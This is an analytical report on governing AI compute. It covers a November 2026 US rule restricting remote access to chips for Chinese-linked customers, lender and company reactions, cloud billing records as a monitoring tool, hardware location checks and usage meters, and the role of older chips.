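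The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that analysts think the government wrote the rule in a hurry, leaving drafting errors and loopholes. For example, Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. BIS also exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies only with systems that recommend products or posts, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

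The timing was also political. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. The rule came out four days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

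#### Early effects

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the restrictions would probably slow training of the company's next model. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, expected little effect on cloud revenue because Tencent mainly runs inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The admission about training is more convincing, since companies tend to reassure investors about revenue.

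Lenders reacted quickly too. The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* reports that several bankers had withdrawn from or paused deals with Chinese customers. Even before the rule, lenders had been asking for larger upfront payments and high termination fees. One proposed $300 million loan would pay for chips in Thailand for Tencent's use, and the borrower would have to repay it all early if the US government put Tencent on a restricted list. A data centre operator facing terms like these has good reason to avoid Chinese customers even where BIS might grant a licence.

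### Competition inquiries and public computing

Competition authorities can affect allocation by challenging the deals that tie developers to suppliers. In January 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission staff study concluded that the large cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for a developer to change clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The study was not an enforcement case. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

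Fear of an inquiry may have affected allocation more than the inquiries themselves. That fear is one possible reason Nvidia reportedly paused some of its AI Compute Partnership deals.

Public computing programmes give researchers chips they could not afford to rent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as pools of publicly funded capacity with broad access. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained its BLOOM model on a publicly funded supercomputer. Training drew about 150 kilowatts on average, slightly more than one GB200 rack, while OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Programmes on the scale of BLOOM help universities study AI, but they would have to be far larger to change who can build a frontier model.

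### Clouds as record keepers

A government that wants to know who is training large models could start with the cloud companies. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power and keep detailed records to bill their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI computing by how close they are to working. Billing records, which already include the type of chip, hours used, network layout and power drawn, are among the few that governments could use now.

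These records would not usually show what a customer is doing, but software can often infer it because training uses power and networks heavily and steadily. In one set of tests, classifiers identified training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

The United States has tried a requirement of this kind. Under a 2023 executive order, cloud companies had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast networking. In 8-bit arithmetic that is about 50,000 H100s:

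*10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500*

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule applies to about 750 H100s or more, so it covers much smaller customers than the order did, but only those with ties to the listed countries.

The main weakness of cloud records is that each provider sees only its own customers. A developer can split its work among several clouds or use its own data centre. Regulators would need to combine records from different companies. The combined records would give regulators, and anyone who stole the data, a detailed picture of each developer's plans.

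### Checking location and use in the hardware

Export rules depend on knowing where chips are after the sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology and a high-technology way to check. In the low-technology one, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. These inspections could begin at once, but governments and data centre owners would have to let the inspectors in.

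Alternatively, a chip could help confirm its own location by replying to messages from servers in known places, signing each reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within about 400 kilometres. A smuggler could delay a reply but could not make it arrive sooner. However, anyone who extracted the secret key could use it to reply from another machine, making the chip appear to be where that machine is.

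Hardware could also limit what chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links outside it. Such a group could answer customers' requests, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not usefully join a large training run, which needs far more.

A more ambitious idea is a meter on the chip that counts operations and stops the chip when a licence runs out. One design would put up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Making the meter resistant to tampering is much harder than fitting it on the chip, and Ansari found no working prototypes. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread.

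Governments and companies already use simpler methods to track chips. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, and Nvidia has a tool called Fleet Intelligence. These may be enough to catch a careless reseller, but a government that controlled the building housing the chips could probably defeat them. For this reason, Ansari thinks the tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

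### Whether private control counts as governance

Oracle's cancellation and Nvidia's restrictions are good evidence that chips are excludable. US officials reportedly had to persuade only one company to keep 100,000 chips from Tencent. They could not have kept a published algorithm from Tencent in the same way.

A sceptic would point out that these companies answer to shareholders. Oracle agreed to the lease before cancelling it. Nvidia opposed the remote-access rule and reportedly gave its own instruction only verbally. Nvidia's earlier choices among customers had commercial motives, and Google probably had commercial motives for limiting Meta's capacity too. If the political pressure stopped, Nvidia and Oracle could earn billions of dollars by serving Chinese customers again.

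Supporters of compute governance can answer that the law exists to change those incentives. A cloud company that ignores the November rule risks losing future supplies of chips, so complying serves its shareholders. A regulator also needs the suppliers' customer lists, tracking systems and billing records, regardless of why the suppliers created them.

That answer is convincing for export controls, where the government knows whom it wants to exclude, but much less so for the safety aims Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Nearly all these restrictions depend on where a customer or its parent company is based, and they do not limit what an American developer may train. The evidence shows that suppliers can withhold chips when a government presses them, but not that they would refuse a rich customer because its model was dangerous.

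### Whether older chips weaken the rules

Rules that restricted only the newest chips would leave a large gap, because older chips such as CoreWeave's A100s stay in use for years, and enough of them can match a smaller number of new ones. BIS relied on the difference between generations when it allowed H200s but not Blackwell chips into China. However, a million H200s have about the same peak computing speed as 400,000 GB200s.

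The November rule largely avoids this problem because BIS bases the threshold on total computing power, which a customer reaches with 750 older chips or 330 newer ones. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns, so they remain covered as they age. It does not apply to chips already inside China.

How much older chips matter depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep China behind, they matter less each year, because the world's 8-bit computing power has been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips would have 38% of its original share of the world total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three.

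If the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, older chips matter more each year, because they keep their full computing power while better algorithms reduce the amount needed. A stock of chips that is too small in 2026 might be large enough in 2029. Tighter limits on new chips would not help, because the owner would already have the chips it needs.

The long working lives of chips also delay any plan that depends on new hardware. If Blackwell chips last as long as CoreWeave's A100s, some will still be running in 2033 without a location check or a meter. Inspectors could count those chips as easily as new ones if the owners gave them access.
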